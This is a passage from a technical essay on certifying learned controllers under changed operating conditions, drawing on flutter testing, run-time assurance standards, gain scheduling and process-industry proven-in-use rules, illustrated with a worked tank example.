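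These results suggest that learned distances improve behaviour on average. In the dark room, the return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 while the cost nearly halved. But the costs in the table for the point and car robots exclude the first episodes, in which the shielded controller had the higher cost. Early violations may be acceptable in a benchmark, where they lose points, but a chemical plant has to operate safely from the first episode. Kwon and colleagues say their analysis does not certify the safety of the closed loop.

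Networks that predict danger directly have a similar weakness. Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. It wrongly predicted safety in 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 17.6 per cent on uneven ground. SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, missed 16.8 and 24.8 per cent. The paper calls these errors "false positives", although most safety work calls a missed danger a false negative.

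The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the paper's figures for flat ground are inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 62 per cent there, although the critic wrongly predicted danger in 7.4 per cent of safe episodes. If 8.0 and 7.4 per cent are the error rates among unsafe and safe episodes, the accuracy should be above 92 per cent, and if they are shares of all episodes, it should be about 85 per cent.

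A similarity assumption based on a learned distance is fairly easy to refute before deployment. An optimiser can search the simulator, under the new conditions, for two states that are close together in the representation but have very different safety margins. One such pair disproves the claimed limit on how much margins can differ at that distance. Random pairs are a much weaker test, because most will be far apart or have similar margins.

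### Lipschitz constants measured in old conditions

A shift can also change how fast the margin varies between states that are close by an ordinary physical measure. The tank's 100 tests covered the whole domain only because L was 4. If the true L is 8, each test covers a square with sides of 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the tests cover only a quarter of the domain. With six variables, the same doubling of L would cut coverage to a sixty-fourth of what it was.

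A small change in the dynamics can double L over a long run. If engineers derive L by compounding the stretch per step over 100 steps, L rises from about 4 to about 8 when the stretch rises from 1.0139 to 1.0210.

Saturation, the point where a valve or motor can do no more, is a common cause. With water, the tank at level 0.8 drains at any feed rate up to 1, so the margin does not depend on the feed rate. With syrup, the fully open valve cannot keep up with feed rates above 0.6, and between 0.6 and 0.95 each additional 0.1 of feed rate lowers the margin by 0.2. The magnitude of the margin's slope has risen from 0 to 2 without any change in the network, and an estimate of L from pairs of water runs would not detect this increase.

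Contact has a more abrupt effect. If a robot's foot clears a stone by a millimetre, the robot walks on, but if the foot is a millimetre lower, it catches and the robot may fall. Tests on flat ground don't cover that boundary. Ju and colleagues penalised sharp changes in their critic's output during training to make it vary smoothly, but such a penalty applies only at the states in the training data. On uneven ground, the critic still missed a larger share of failures.

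Some safety filters contain a similar constant. The 2025 shield of Kwon and colleagues skips its full check when the robot is farther from danger than a preset distance of 0.275, on the assumption that the robot cannot move that far in one step. The full check ran on only 7 to 29 per cent of steps, depending on the task, so safety on the rest depended on this assumption. If the robot's mass falls from 0.3 to 0.15 times normal, the same force gives it twice the acceleration. A preset distance with a wide margin can still be large enough, but one set just above the largest movement seen in training could not.

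Engineers who consider the problem manageable can point out that the network's own Lipschitz constant is calculated from its weights, which do not change when conditions shift, so only the plant's constant needs a safety factor. Such a factor is practical for a few variables, since doubling L to 8 raises the tank's tests from 100 to 400, but with six variables the same doubling raises the number of tests from a million to 64 million.

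Engineers can refute an old value of L with one pair of starts in the new conditions whose margins differ by more than L times the distance between them. The best places to look for such a pair are on either side of each switching point, near the feed rate at which the valve saturates, and wherever parts come into contact. Engineers can often predict where these boundaries will move from physical limits such as pump capacity and outlet size.

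### Errors that build up during a run

A controller's actions help determine which states it meets next, so one mistake can lead to a state in which further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a controller errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar states, and in the worst case every action after its first error is also wrong. An error at the first of T steps spoils T actions, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is therefore at most

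ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5 wrong actions per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Doubling the run's length roughly quadruples the number. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic result of this kind in 2010 for controllers that learn by imitating an expert. They showed that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the run's length.

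The result is a serious objection to any safety case that counts how often a network chooses the right action in recorded states. It matters less for the tank, where each margin comes from a complete run and so already includes the effect of 100 successive decisions. But a shift in conditions can bring the problem back. With syrup, the run that starts at level 0.8 and feed rate 1 leaves the tested square after 25 steps, and the network then operates at levels where training may never have shaped its output.

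Ju and colleagues observe that robots seldom fall at the moment of the mistake; a scuffed foot or a poor recovery step may lead to a fall several steps later. A filter that predicts only one step ahead can miss this, so they trained their critic to predict further ahead. Under strong pushes, a horizon of half a second worked best. Extending it to a full second tended to give worse results, because distant failures are harder to learn and the critic became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. They also kept the filter active during training, because it changes the states the controller encounters.

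Feedback is the main reason to think compounding errors are manageable. If the closed loop always returns to familiar states within five steps, each error spoils at most five actions, and the expected total in the example falls from 5 to 0.5. Reinforcement learning also gives the controller practice in the states its own actions produce. For imitation learning, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed in 2011 that the expert also label the states the learner reaches, which can reduce the growth in total error to roughly linear.

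Engineers can measure recovery directly by forcing a wrong action in the simulator. When the tank holds water, the feed rate is 0.6 and the classical controller is running, shutting the valve for five steps raises the level from 0.5 to 0.56. The excess then halves about every 14 steps. The engineers should repeat this test under the new conditions and throughout the domain. If any run drifts further away after the valve reopens, the assumption is false there.

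### Overlap between old and new conditions

The statistical correction for a changed schedule works only if there is a limit on how much more frequent any state has become. The 2025 robot tests had no such limit because the new parameter values lay outside the range used in training.

Overlap gets harder to maintain as the number of variables grows. Suppose each variable used to range evenly from 0 to 1 and now ranges evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. For any one variable, 10 per cent of the new values are outside the old range, but with ten independent variables, 65 per cent of the new states have at least one variable outside its old range.

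States that are merely rare in the old conditions cause almost as much trouble. After the crashes behind a braking car, Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network in a simulator where each car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step. The network had no crashes in 1,000 random runs behind a braking car, but a formal verifier found 11,059 regions of inputs in which it produced an unsafe action. Prebet and colleagues simulated one run from each region in both settings, and 8,713 runs crashed behind a braking car and 4,852 in ordinary traffic.

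These results are compatible because a thousand runs without a crash limit the crash rate to about 0.3 per cent for starts drawn as in the test, and the regions may be very small. But if the regions held 0.1 per cent of the old starts and 5 per cent of the starts in new traffic, some states would be at least 50 times as frequent as before.

Lack of overlap is usually the easiest of the six failures to repair. Engineers can widen the training conditions, as Prebet and colleagues did, or simulate fresh starts from the planned schedule. They can also test for overlap by training a simple classifier to tell recorded old states from planned new ones. If the classifier succeeds almost every time, the two sets hardly overlap. It can also detect new combinations, such as a high level with a low feed rate, that a range check on each variable would miss.

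### Detectors of unfamiliar conditions

An obvious precaution against a failed similarity assumption is a detector that warns when conditions no longer resemble those in training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a learned controller for a simulated lunar lander, fitting each detector to normal flights and then introducing nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors reliably recognised corrupted sensor readings and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed readings and changes in how the craft responds to its controls were difficult to detect.

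The failures that matter most for the ranking are hard to detect. A level reading that arrives ten steps late still looks normal, and a valve that opens to 0.4 when the controller commands 0.6 can leave every level and feed rate within its normal range. To catch either fault, a detector has to compare the state, the action and the next state, which requires an accurate model of normal dynamics. Detectors therefore work best when new readings look unusual, as when overlap fails, and worst on missing variables and model errors.

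Each detection method also has its own weakness. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data, can sometimes reconstruct abnormal data just as well. Disagreement among several models suggests that a state is unfamiliar, but it does not measure the probability of failure. A running total of small deviations is better at detecting lasting shifts than single events. Another detector in the comparison raises an alarm only when its prediction error exceeds the largest error in a separate set of normal data. This keeps false alarms rare, but the detector misses any shift that produces smaller errors.

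The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses just two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong competitors and needed about one six-hundredth of the computation. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many different anomalies show up in a few simple statistics. The computation required is therefore no reason to omit a detector. However, the warning may come too late, because an average over an episode is complete only when the episode ends, and the tank with syrup overflows 12 steps before that.

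Engineers should test a safety case's detector on the specific shifts that would defeat the argument, including delays and changed responses to actions. For each shift, they should record how long the alarm takes and how much margin is left when it sounds. An alarm at step 90 would count as a success under many accuracy scores, but it would come too late to protect the tank.

### When the argument and the monitor fail together

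A monitor adds nothing to the transfer argument if both use the same similarity measure, because any error in that measure affects both. Suppose the safety case accepts any start within 0.05 of a tested one, and the monitor raises an alarm at any start farther away. The monitor then raises alarms only at starts the safety case doesn't cover, and never at a start that was wrongly accepted. With syrup in the tank, the safety case and the monitor rely on the same two readings, and both classify the start as familiar.

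The connection can be less obvious when the parts have different names. In the 2025 shield of Kwon and colleagues, the controller and the shield's predictions rely on the same estimate of the current dynamics. In the 2026 shield of Kwon and colleagues, the part that proposes actions and the part that estimates their cost start from the same representation. Sharing saves computation and may improve average results. But if the shared part fails to distinguish a new condition from a familiar one, the controller may choose the wrong action and the shield may approve it.

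Engineers can check for a common cause by collecting every test case so far in which the transfer argument accepted an unsafe start, then running the monitor on those cases alone. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of all dangerous states may catch none of these, so the safety case should use the detection rate on these cases rather than the overall rate.

The remedy is to have the monitor measure something that the argument does not use. An alarm that goes off at level 1.2 needs no measure of similarity, and it works whether syrup, a blocked outlet or a fault in the network has raised the level. The alarm needs its own level sensor, because if it shared the controller's, a sensor stuck at 0.8 would give both the same wrong reading.

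## Aviation practice: widening the flight envelope in steps and keeping a backup controller

Test pilots regularly fly new aircraft in conditions where nobody has flown them before. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and load at which it may fly, and flight-test teams widen it in steps. They start well inside it, where the design calculations are most reliable. Before each flight, they predict the instrument readings for the next combination. They then fly it, compare the readings with the prediction, and continue only if the two agree.

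Each step rests on a small transfer claim, that a model checked at the points already flown will also hold at the next one. Comparing the measured response with the prediction therefore tests the model as well as the aircraft. If the tail vibrates for twice as long as predicted, the team stops even if the aircraft lands undamaged, because the same model was used to judge that the next point is safe.

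### Flutter clearance

Flutter is a vibration in which the air feeds energy into a wing or tail faster than the structure can absorb it. It can destroy an aircraft within seconds. Engineers watch for it by measuring damping, which describes how quickly a vibration dies away. Flutter begins at the speed where damping reaches zero. A typical clearance programme runs as follows:

1. Shake the aircraft on the ground, measure its natural frequencies and correct the computer model.
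2. Use the model to predict the frequency and damping of each vibration throughout the envelope.
3. Fly at a steady, fairly low speed, excite the structure with a sharp control movement or a vibrating device, and measure how each vibration dies away.
4. Go to the next speed only if the measurements match the model and the model predicts enough damping there.

US military specifications have long asked for a damping coefficient of at least 0.03, at which a vibration loses about 9 per cent of its amplitude per cycle. Suppose a team obtains these (invented) figures for one vibration of the tail:

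| Speed, knots | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 350 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| 400 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 450 | 0.050 | not yet flown |

At 400 knots the damping is still well above the 0.03 minimum, but it has fallen by 0.019 since the previous point, almost twice the predicted 0.010. A straight line through the last two measurements gives 0.036 at 450 knots, which would pass. If the fall keeps steepening at the same rate, the damping there will be 0.023, below the minimum. Three measurements are too few to tell which projection is right, so the team should correct the model or take a much smaller step.

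Michael Kehoe's 1995 NASA history of flutter testing explains why flight testers are cautious. Engineers cannot reliably extrapolate damping to higher speeds, a change of a few knots can make a stable aircraft unstable, and crews still have to fly close to the flutter speed to detect the danger.

The US certification rule for large aircraft, section 25.629, also relies on a transfer claim. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft is free of flutter up to 15 per cent beyond its design dive speed, where the air pressure on the structure is 32 per cent higher. Flight tests stop at the highest speed that pilots demonstrate in a dive, so the manufacturer must rely on analysis for the rest of the range. The tests must show a proper margin of damping at every speed up to that limit, and no "large and rapid reduction" in damping as the aircraft nears it, to guard against a sudden loss of damping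 just beyond the tested range.

### Building up to a learned controller's limits

The step-by-step comparison applies to learned controllers with almost no change. The tank's engineers could start the real plant at level 0.5 and a feed rate of 0.3, predict the peak level, run the plant, and raise the feed rate by 0.1 if the measured peak agrees with the prediction. They should also compare the predicted and measured levels over the whole run, since a slow valve may change the timing long before it could cause an overflow.

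But the comparison would not find the tank's faulty band, which lies between the runs at 0.5 and 0.6. Even a run at 0.54 would show no sign of trouble. A flutter test relies on damping for some warning, because the structure and the air forces usually change gradually with speed. A network can switch from correct to disastrous behavior without any such warning.

An exact copy of the network can run in the simulator, so between two tested points the engineers are unsure only about the plant. Physical tests should therefore check the plant model, and finely spaced simulation runs or a proof over whole regions should check the network. For the tank, simulated runs starting from level 0.5, at feed-rate steps of 0.001, would put about 40 runs in the faulty band.

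DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used this stepwise approach to test learned controllers in real flight. It reported in 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones, and finally to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

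Over those flights the team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which complicates the safety argument. A flutter team tests the same airframe at every test point, but a retrained network is a new controller. Test results from the previous network apply to the new one only if the engineers can show that the change does not affect them.

### Gain scheduling

Conventional flight control also relies on interpolation. Control surfaces have more effect at high speed, so a controller tuned for a slow approach would overreact in fast cruise. With gain scheduling, engineers design a simple controller for each of several flight conditions and interpolate the controllers' settings, called gains, between those conditions. During flight, the control system selects the gains based on measured quantities such as speed and altitude.

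Suppose the effect of the control surfaces is proportional to q, the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air. To get the same response everywhere, the gain K has to satisfy:

K × q = 10

Designs at q = 10 and q = 20 therefore have gains of 1 and 0.5. At q = 15, interpolation gives 0.75 instead of the exact 0.67, so the aircraft responds 12.5 per cent more strongly than intended, which is the largest error between the two designs. If the second design were at q = 40, the largest error would be 56 per cent. Engineers can calculate these errors because they know the physical relation that the interpolation approximates.

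In an influential analysis from the early 1990s, Jeff Shamma and Michael Athans examined two rules of thumb for gain scheduling. The variable that selects the gains should capture how the plant's behavior changes, and it should vary slowly. Engineers also have to check stability between the design points, as a small example makes clear. Two controllers each try to bring the variables a and b to zero:

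- Under the first, the next a is 0.5a + 2b and the next b is 0.5b.
- Under the second, the next a is 0.5a and the next b is 2a + 0.5b.

Each controller works on its own, but averaging them changes a to 0.5a + b and b to a + 0.5b at each step, so if both variables start at 1, they grow by 50 per cent every step. Rapid switching can be just as bad, because alternating between the two controllers eventually makes the system's state grow about 4.5-fold every two steps.

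Most of the justification for interpolation does not apply to a learned controller, because its designers did not choose settings at known flight conditions and connect them with a formula. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the network is smooth enough, such as a bound calculated from its weights.

Engineers can also keep the scheduled controller and let the network make only small corrections. Suppose the tank's classical controller sets the valve and the network may change the opening by at most 0.1. At a feed rate of 0.58, the faulty network can then close the valve by only 0.1, and the level settles at 0.54 instead of 0.49. The same fault overflowed the tank when the network had full control. The 0.1 limit also applies to corrections that would improve control.

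### Qualification by similarity

Manufacturers seldom repeat every test when they reuse a piece of equipment. They argue instead that the new item is so like a qualified one that the old results still apply. European space standards state the conditions strictly. Equipment can reuse its earlier qualification in full only if:

- its design has not changed;
- the earlier tests were at least as severe as the new mission requires;
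- the same manufacturer makes it with the same tools and processes.

A harsher environment calls for extra tests, and a modified design may need a full new test programme. Similarly, the US flutter rule requires new flight flutter tests for a modified aircraft unless the applicant shows that the modification has an insignificant effect on stability.

A learned controller counts as "unchanged" only if the weights, the input processing, the sensors, the computer that runs the network, the plant and the operational design domain all stay the same. The computer is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to what the network learned. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that EASA wants an impact analysis whenever the hardware or software platform changes, and that earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

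A shared architecture and training method is weak evidence that a retrained network is similar to the old one, because two such networks can agree on all the test data and differ elsewhere. Comparing their outputs gives better evidence. Suppose a verifier proves that the old and new networks never differ by more than 0.1 in valve opening anywhere below the overflow level. A difference of 0.1 changes the tank's level by at most 0.0024 per step. If the closed loop under the old network never increases the distance between two runs, then after 100 steps the new run is within 0.24 of the old one. Every starting state with a verified margin of 0.3 therefore remains safe. If the networks could differ by 0.2, the runs could differ by 0.48, and the old runs would no longer be enough to show that those starting states are safe.

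### Switching while recovery is still possible

Run-time assurance limits the damage when these arguments fail. The main aviation standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body wrote with unmanned aircraft in mind. The learned controller is what the standard calls a complex function, and it need not have gone through conventional aviation assurance. Around it are four kinds of component that do need assurance, to a level that depends on the hazard:

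- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency.
- A safety monitor watches the controller's output, the aircraft's behavior or both.
- A switch determines whose commands reach the aircraft.
- One or more recovery functions take over when the monitor selects them.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the aircraft reaches a safety limit, so its trigger threshold lies inside that limit. The space between the threshold and the limit is the recovery region. After the switch, the aircraft may return to normal operation or stay safely in the recovery region under the backup. If it crosses the safety limit, the run-time assurance has failed.

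The tank's engineers can calculate how late the switch may come. The monitor and valve need seven steps, plus one if the monitor detects the crossing late. In the worst case, with the outlet shut and a feed rate of 1, the level rises by 0.16 over those eight steps, so the threshold must be below 1.34. If the sensor can read 0.05 too low, the threshold must be below 1.29. The existing threshold of 1.2 meets both limits with some room for error.

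The threshold could also vary with the feed rate F:

threshold = 1.5 − 0.16 × F

This ignores sensor error, but it would let the network operate up to level 1.45 when the feed rate is 0.3. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin. They also require more measurements, in this case a reliable reading of the feed rate.

No threshold helps if the backup cannot control the plant, as when the tank's outlet is half blocked. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, therefore calls for developers to verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. This is harder than verifying it for normal service, because the aircraft may be at an odd angle or in a fast roll when the backup takes over from a faulty network.

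ASTM defines the coverage of the whole system with sets of operating points. If D_RF is the set of points from which at least one recovery function is safe, and D_M the set where at least one monitor can detect misbehavior, then:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

Outside D_RTA, the system sets no bound on what the aircraft does. A reviewer should check how the developers accounted for delays in this calculation, because a point can belong to both sets at the moment of detection and the aircraft can still leave D_RF before the backup takes effect. The standard separately requires designers to quantify delays, and the safest approach is to include the longest delay when calculating D_RF.

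### Ground-collision avoidance in service

The clearest example of a backup controller in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which protects fighter pilots who lose consciousness or fail to notice the ground. It continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. It warns the pilot and takes control if the pilot does not respond (Brat and Pai). On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

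By a rough calculation, a fighter diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 470 metres of height while pulling out at four times the acceleration of gravity. It loses another 350 metres if it first spends two seconds rolling upright. The system therefore has to act by about 820 metres above flat ground, and the aircraft loses nearly 180 metres more for each further second of delay. Acting much earlier would interrupt legitimate low flying, and pilots might switch the system off.

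Auto-GCAS is strong evidence that an automatic backup can take over in time and be useful in service. It is weaker evidence that a backup would work with learned controllers, because the "complex function" Auto-GCAS supervises is a human pilot. Pilots seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, and the system guards against only that hazard. A faulty network could need the backup far more often and from more unusual positions.

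### How much a backup can excuse

Engineers disagree about how much assurance the learned controller itself still needs. ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional design assurance, but tells designers not to use it to make up for a poor complex function. Brat and Pai say that developers who add a backup still have to meet their obligations for the function it protects.

Simple arithmetic supports Brat and Pai. Suppose a network needs rescuing on one flight in 1,000, and the backup fails in one rescue out of 1,000. One flight in a million then ends in an accident. If a poorer network needs rescuing on one flight in ten, the same backup would leave one accident in 10,000 flights. Both figures assume that whatever makes a rescue necessary does not also disable the backup. Brat and Pai ask for as much independence as possible, and for checks that real operating conditions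 match those the monitor and backup were designed for.

If the tank's monitor returned control to the network as soon as the level fell below 1.2, a faulty network would shut the valve again and control would keep switching between the network and the backup, which ASTM calls chattering. Waiting until the level falls to 0.8 lengthens the cycle to about 80 steps at a feed rate of 0.58, but doesn't fix the fault. If no known disturbance explains a switch to the backup, the tank's engineers would do better to keep the backup in control until someone has found the cause.

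Some tasks have no safe fallback. A plant can often stop its feed, but an aircraft a few metres above the runway must land or climb away, and both take skill. ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Relying on a human requires a separate timing analysis, because a pilot who has been watching a screen may take several seconds to understand the situation. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

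### Where the rules stand

As of early December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a settled route for approving a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. Aviation safety levels run from A, where a function's failure could destroy the aircraft, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Most current work on machine learning is on functions at the lower levels.

EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning among the techniques the proposal covers. The two restrictions that matter most for controllers, which EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, are an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be and a ban on learning during operation. Developers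 must retrain the model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change process. 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge* describes the first restriction as excluding systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

The timetable for systems that act on their own is much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that act automatically under human oversight. A learned controller that moves the control surfaces would presumably belong in that group or a more autonomous one.

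The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, which is non-binding guidance, adds reinforcement learning. Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system. Engineers cannot trace each output of a network to a written requirement, so EASA treats the declared operational domain as a "proxy" for that traceability. This is a reasonable way to define responsibility, but a state inside the domain can still be unsafe, like those in the tank's faulty band.

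The paper also allows for "shadow operations" to gather data in service. Usually this means that a new system runs alongside the existing one without controlling anything. This is a good way to find unfamiliar inputs and missing variables, but it has a serious gap when the new system is a controller. The existing controller or pilot determines which states occur, so the network is never tested in the states its own mistakes would lead to.

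A joint industry committee is writing the detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, but the work has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The 2025 draft covered only models at level C or below that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

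The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, works case by case. Its first notable example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the FAA worries that the joint standard emphasises the development process over evidence about the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. These fit the questions about similarity and coverage well. But all six describe the model on its own, and a controller also needs evidence about the closed loop.

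Two recent reports for the FAA show that the methods are unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published in June, examines run-time assurance among other methods and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research behind it ended in September 2024. In July, Paul and colleagues proposed basing the safety argument for their level A runway system on three properties: the developers have defined the right behavior, the system delivers it, and anything else the system does is harmless. The third property is the hardest to show for a network. Their report is research and does not state FAA policy.

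For now, a learned controller has the best prospects of being certified in an aircraft if it performs a narrow function at level C or D and uses a network trained offline to copy an existing controller. Reinforcement learning will take longer because the joint committee has left it to a second issue of its standard. EUROCAE lists the preliminary study of what that issue would need as a draft due in June 2027.

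## Process-control practice: prior use, staged start-up and independent protection

A chemical plant can run for years with the same valves and sensors, so its engineers often have a long record of ordinary service, which a flight-test team lacks. Two international standards set out when such a record counts as safety evidence. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries. Both normally require suppliers to follow prescribed development methods, but a device developed without them can still qualify through its service record. IEC 61508 calls this argument "proven in use", and IEC 61511 calls it "prior use". EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, says the record must come from "very similar applications".

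Both arguments concern devices with a safety function, such as a switch that shuts off the feed when a tank is too full. A learned controller that only runs the normal process needs neither argument, but their conditions are a good test for any safety case that cites a network's operating hours.

### What must be similar

The old service and the new one have to match in four respects. For the tank's network, these are:

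- Device: the computer, sensors and outlet valve are of the same type.
- Version: the weights and the software around them are identical.
- Duty: levels and feed rates cover the same range, and each occurs about as often.
- Environment: the liquid, the temperature and the standard of maintenance are comparable.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence and calls the requirements "very demanding". The plant needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. It also needs records of each device's hours in use and every firmware revision, evidence of the manufacturer's quality management, and regular reviews of the data. For the tank, a dangerous failure raises the level, while a safe one might drain the tank unnecessarily. A log that records only overflows would miss every dangerous failure that an operator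 corrected before the tank overflowed.

The statistics behind these demands come from a simple model. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, start from the fact that software without internal randomness always gives the same output for the same history of inputs. It can still appear to fail at random, because a fault lies dormant until service happens to produce an input history that triggers it. If faults are rare and independent, and the mix of inputs stays the same, the failures together follow a Poisson process with a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of t hours without a failure is then:

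e^(−λt)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives λ ≈ 3/t, the zero-failure bound with hours in place of runs. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that work continuously, the failure count alone would require:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Time on a single device |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
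| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Some standards require less. Schäbe and Braband cite the railway standard EN 50129, which recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for SIL 3 and 4. A million hours without a failure supports a claimed failure rate no lower than 3 in a million per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range, so the recommendation makes sense only alongside other evidence.

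A network with fixed weights fits the model as well as any other software. In the faulty tank, the triggering inputs are feed rates between 0.55 and 0.59, and λ is the rate at which they occur in service. Ten tanks that always run at feed rates between 0.6 and 0.8 could accumulate 300,000 hours without a failure in three and a half years. If a sister plant then installed the same network and ran its tank at a feed rate of 0.58, with one-minute time steps, the tank would overflow in under an hour and a half.

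Ariane 5 is the classic case of a changed duty. Its predecessor, Ariane 4, flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, and its guidance software worked every time. Engineers reused that software in Ariane 5 and reduced the testing because of that record. On the first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration produced a value that the software could not convert, and both the main guidance computer and its backup, which ran the same software, crashed.

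Inputs can also drift when nobody has changed the machine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators became that fast only with practice. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without an incident before the first overdose, counting each treatment as an hour. Even on that generous count, this was a sixth of the hours SIL 1 requires.

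### After retraining or a change of plant

Retraining normally resets the record of prior use to zero. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually has to be treated as a different one after a bug fix, and new weights change far more than a typical fix. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply the proven-in-use route to machine learning and require the same software binary on the same chip, with at least a year of history. They conclude that the whole system needs revalidation after any retraining, because engineers cannot trace which functions the change affects, as they often can with ordinary code.

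A network that engineers retrain every year can therefore never run for more than 8,760 hours on one plant. A full year without a failure would support a claim of at most about one failure every four months. Only a proof that the old and new networks nearly agree, as in the last section, could carry some of the old evidence over.

Another drawback of retraining on service data is that the data mostly record ordinary operation. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) warns that continued learning can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Continued learning can also move the model steadily away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A plant's average performance could therefore improve every year while its controller gets worse at handling a rare upset.

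A change of plant alters the network's duty or environment even though the network itself stays the same, so operating hours logged before the change count as evidence only where the new service resembles the old. Operating experience can meet the standards' requirements when many copies of a fixed network run in parallel and the plant is stable, but it seldom can for a single controller whose owners keep improving it.

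### Protection that does not rely on the controller

Process plants have long kept protection separate from control. The control system holds the process near its target, and an alarm alerts an operator when a reading passes a limit. An interlock forces or blocks an action under a fixed condition. A safety instrumented system does the same with its own sensors, logic and valves, which engineers design to meet a stated safety integrity level (SIL).

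Suppose the tank has such a system in addition to the run-time monitor at level 1.2. A separate sensor trips at level 1.3 and closes a separate valve in the feed pipe. If the network has wrongly shut the outlet at a feed rate of 1, and tripping and closing the valve take eight steps in all, the level peaks at 1.46. The level cannot rise once the feed has stopped, whatever raised it, so nobody has to show that the network generalises.

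However, the trip also depends on assumptions. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a level using an assumed liquid density. If the plant switches from water to an alcohol that is 20 per cent lighter, such a sensor reads 1.2 when the real level is 1.5. The tank then overflows before the reading reaches the trip setting of 1.3.

According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the standards let engineers treat a learned component as not safety-related if they separate it from the protection. To do this, engineers must analyse common-cause failures and failures that spread from one part to the other, and remove their causes. The protection must then meet the full SIL that the learned component would otherwise have needed.

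But the controller affects how often the protection has to act. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps to develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the number of demands on it. At level D, the AI must be segregated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. A network that moves the tank's outlet valve belongs at level C, since its mistakes cause demands on the trip.

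Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that a control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the system itself meets the standard. If demands on the trip come at that rate and it fails on one in 100, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years. If the network actually causes a demand every month, the tank overflows about once in eight years. Above one demand a year, IEC 61508 also requires engineers to assess the trip by its failures per hour instead of its chance of failing when needed, so the original design calculation no longer applies.

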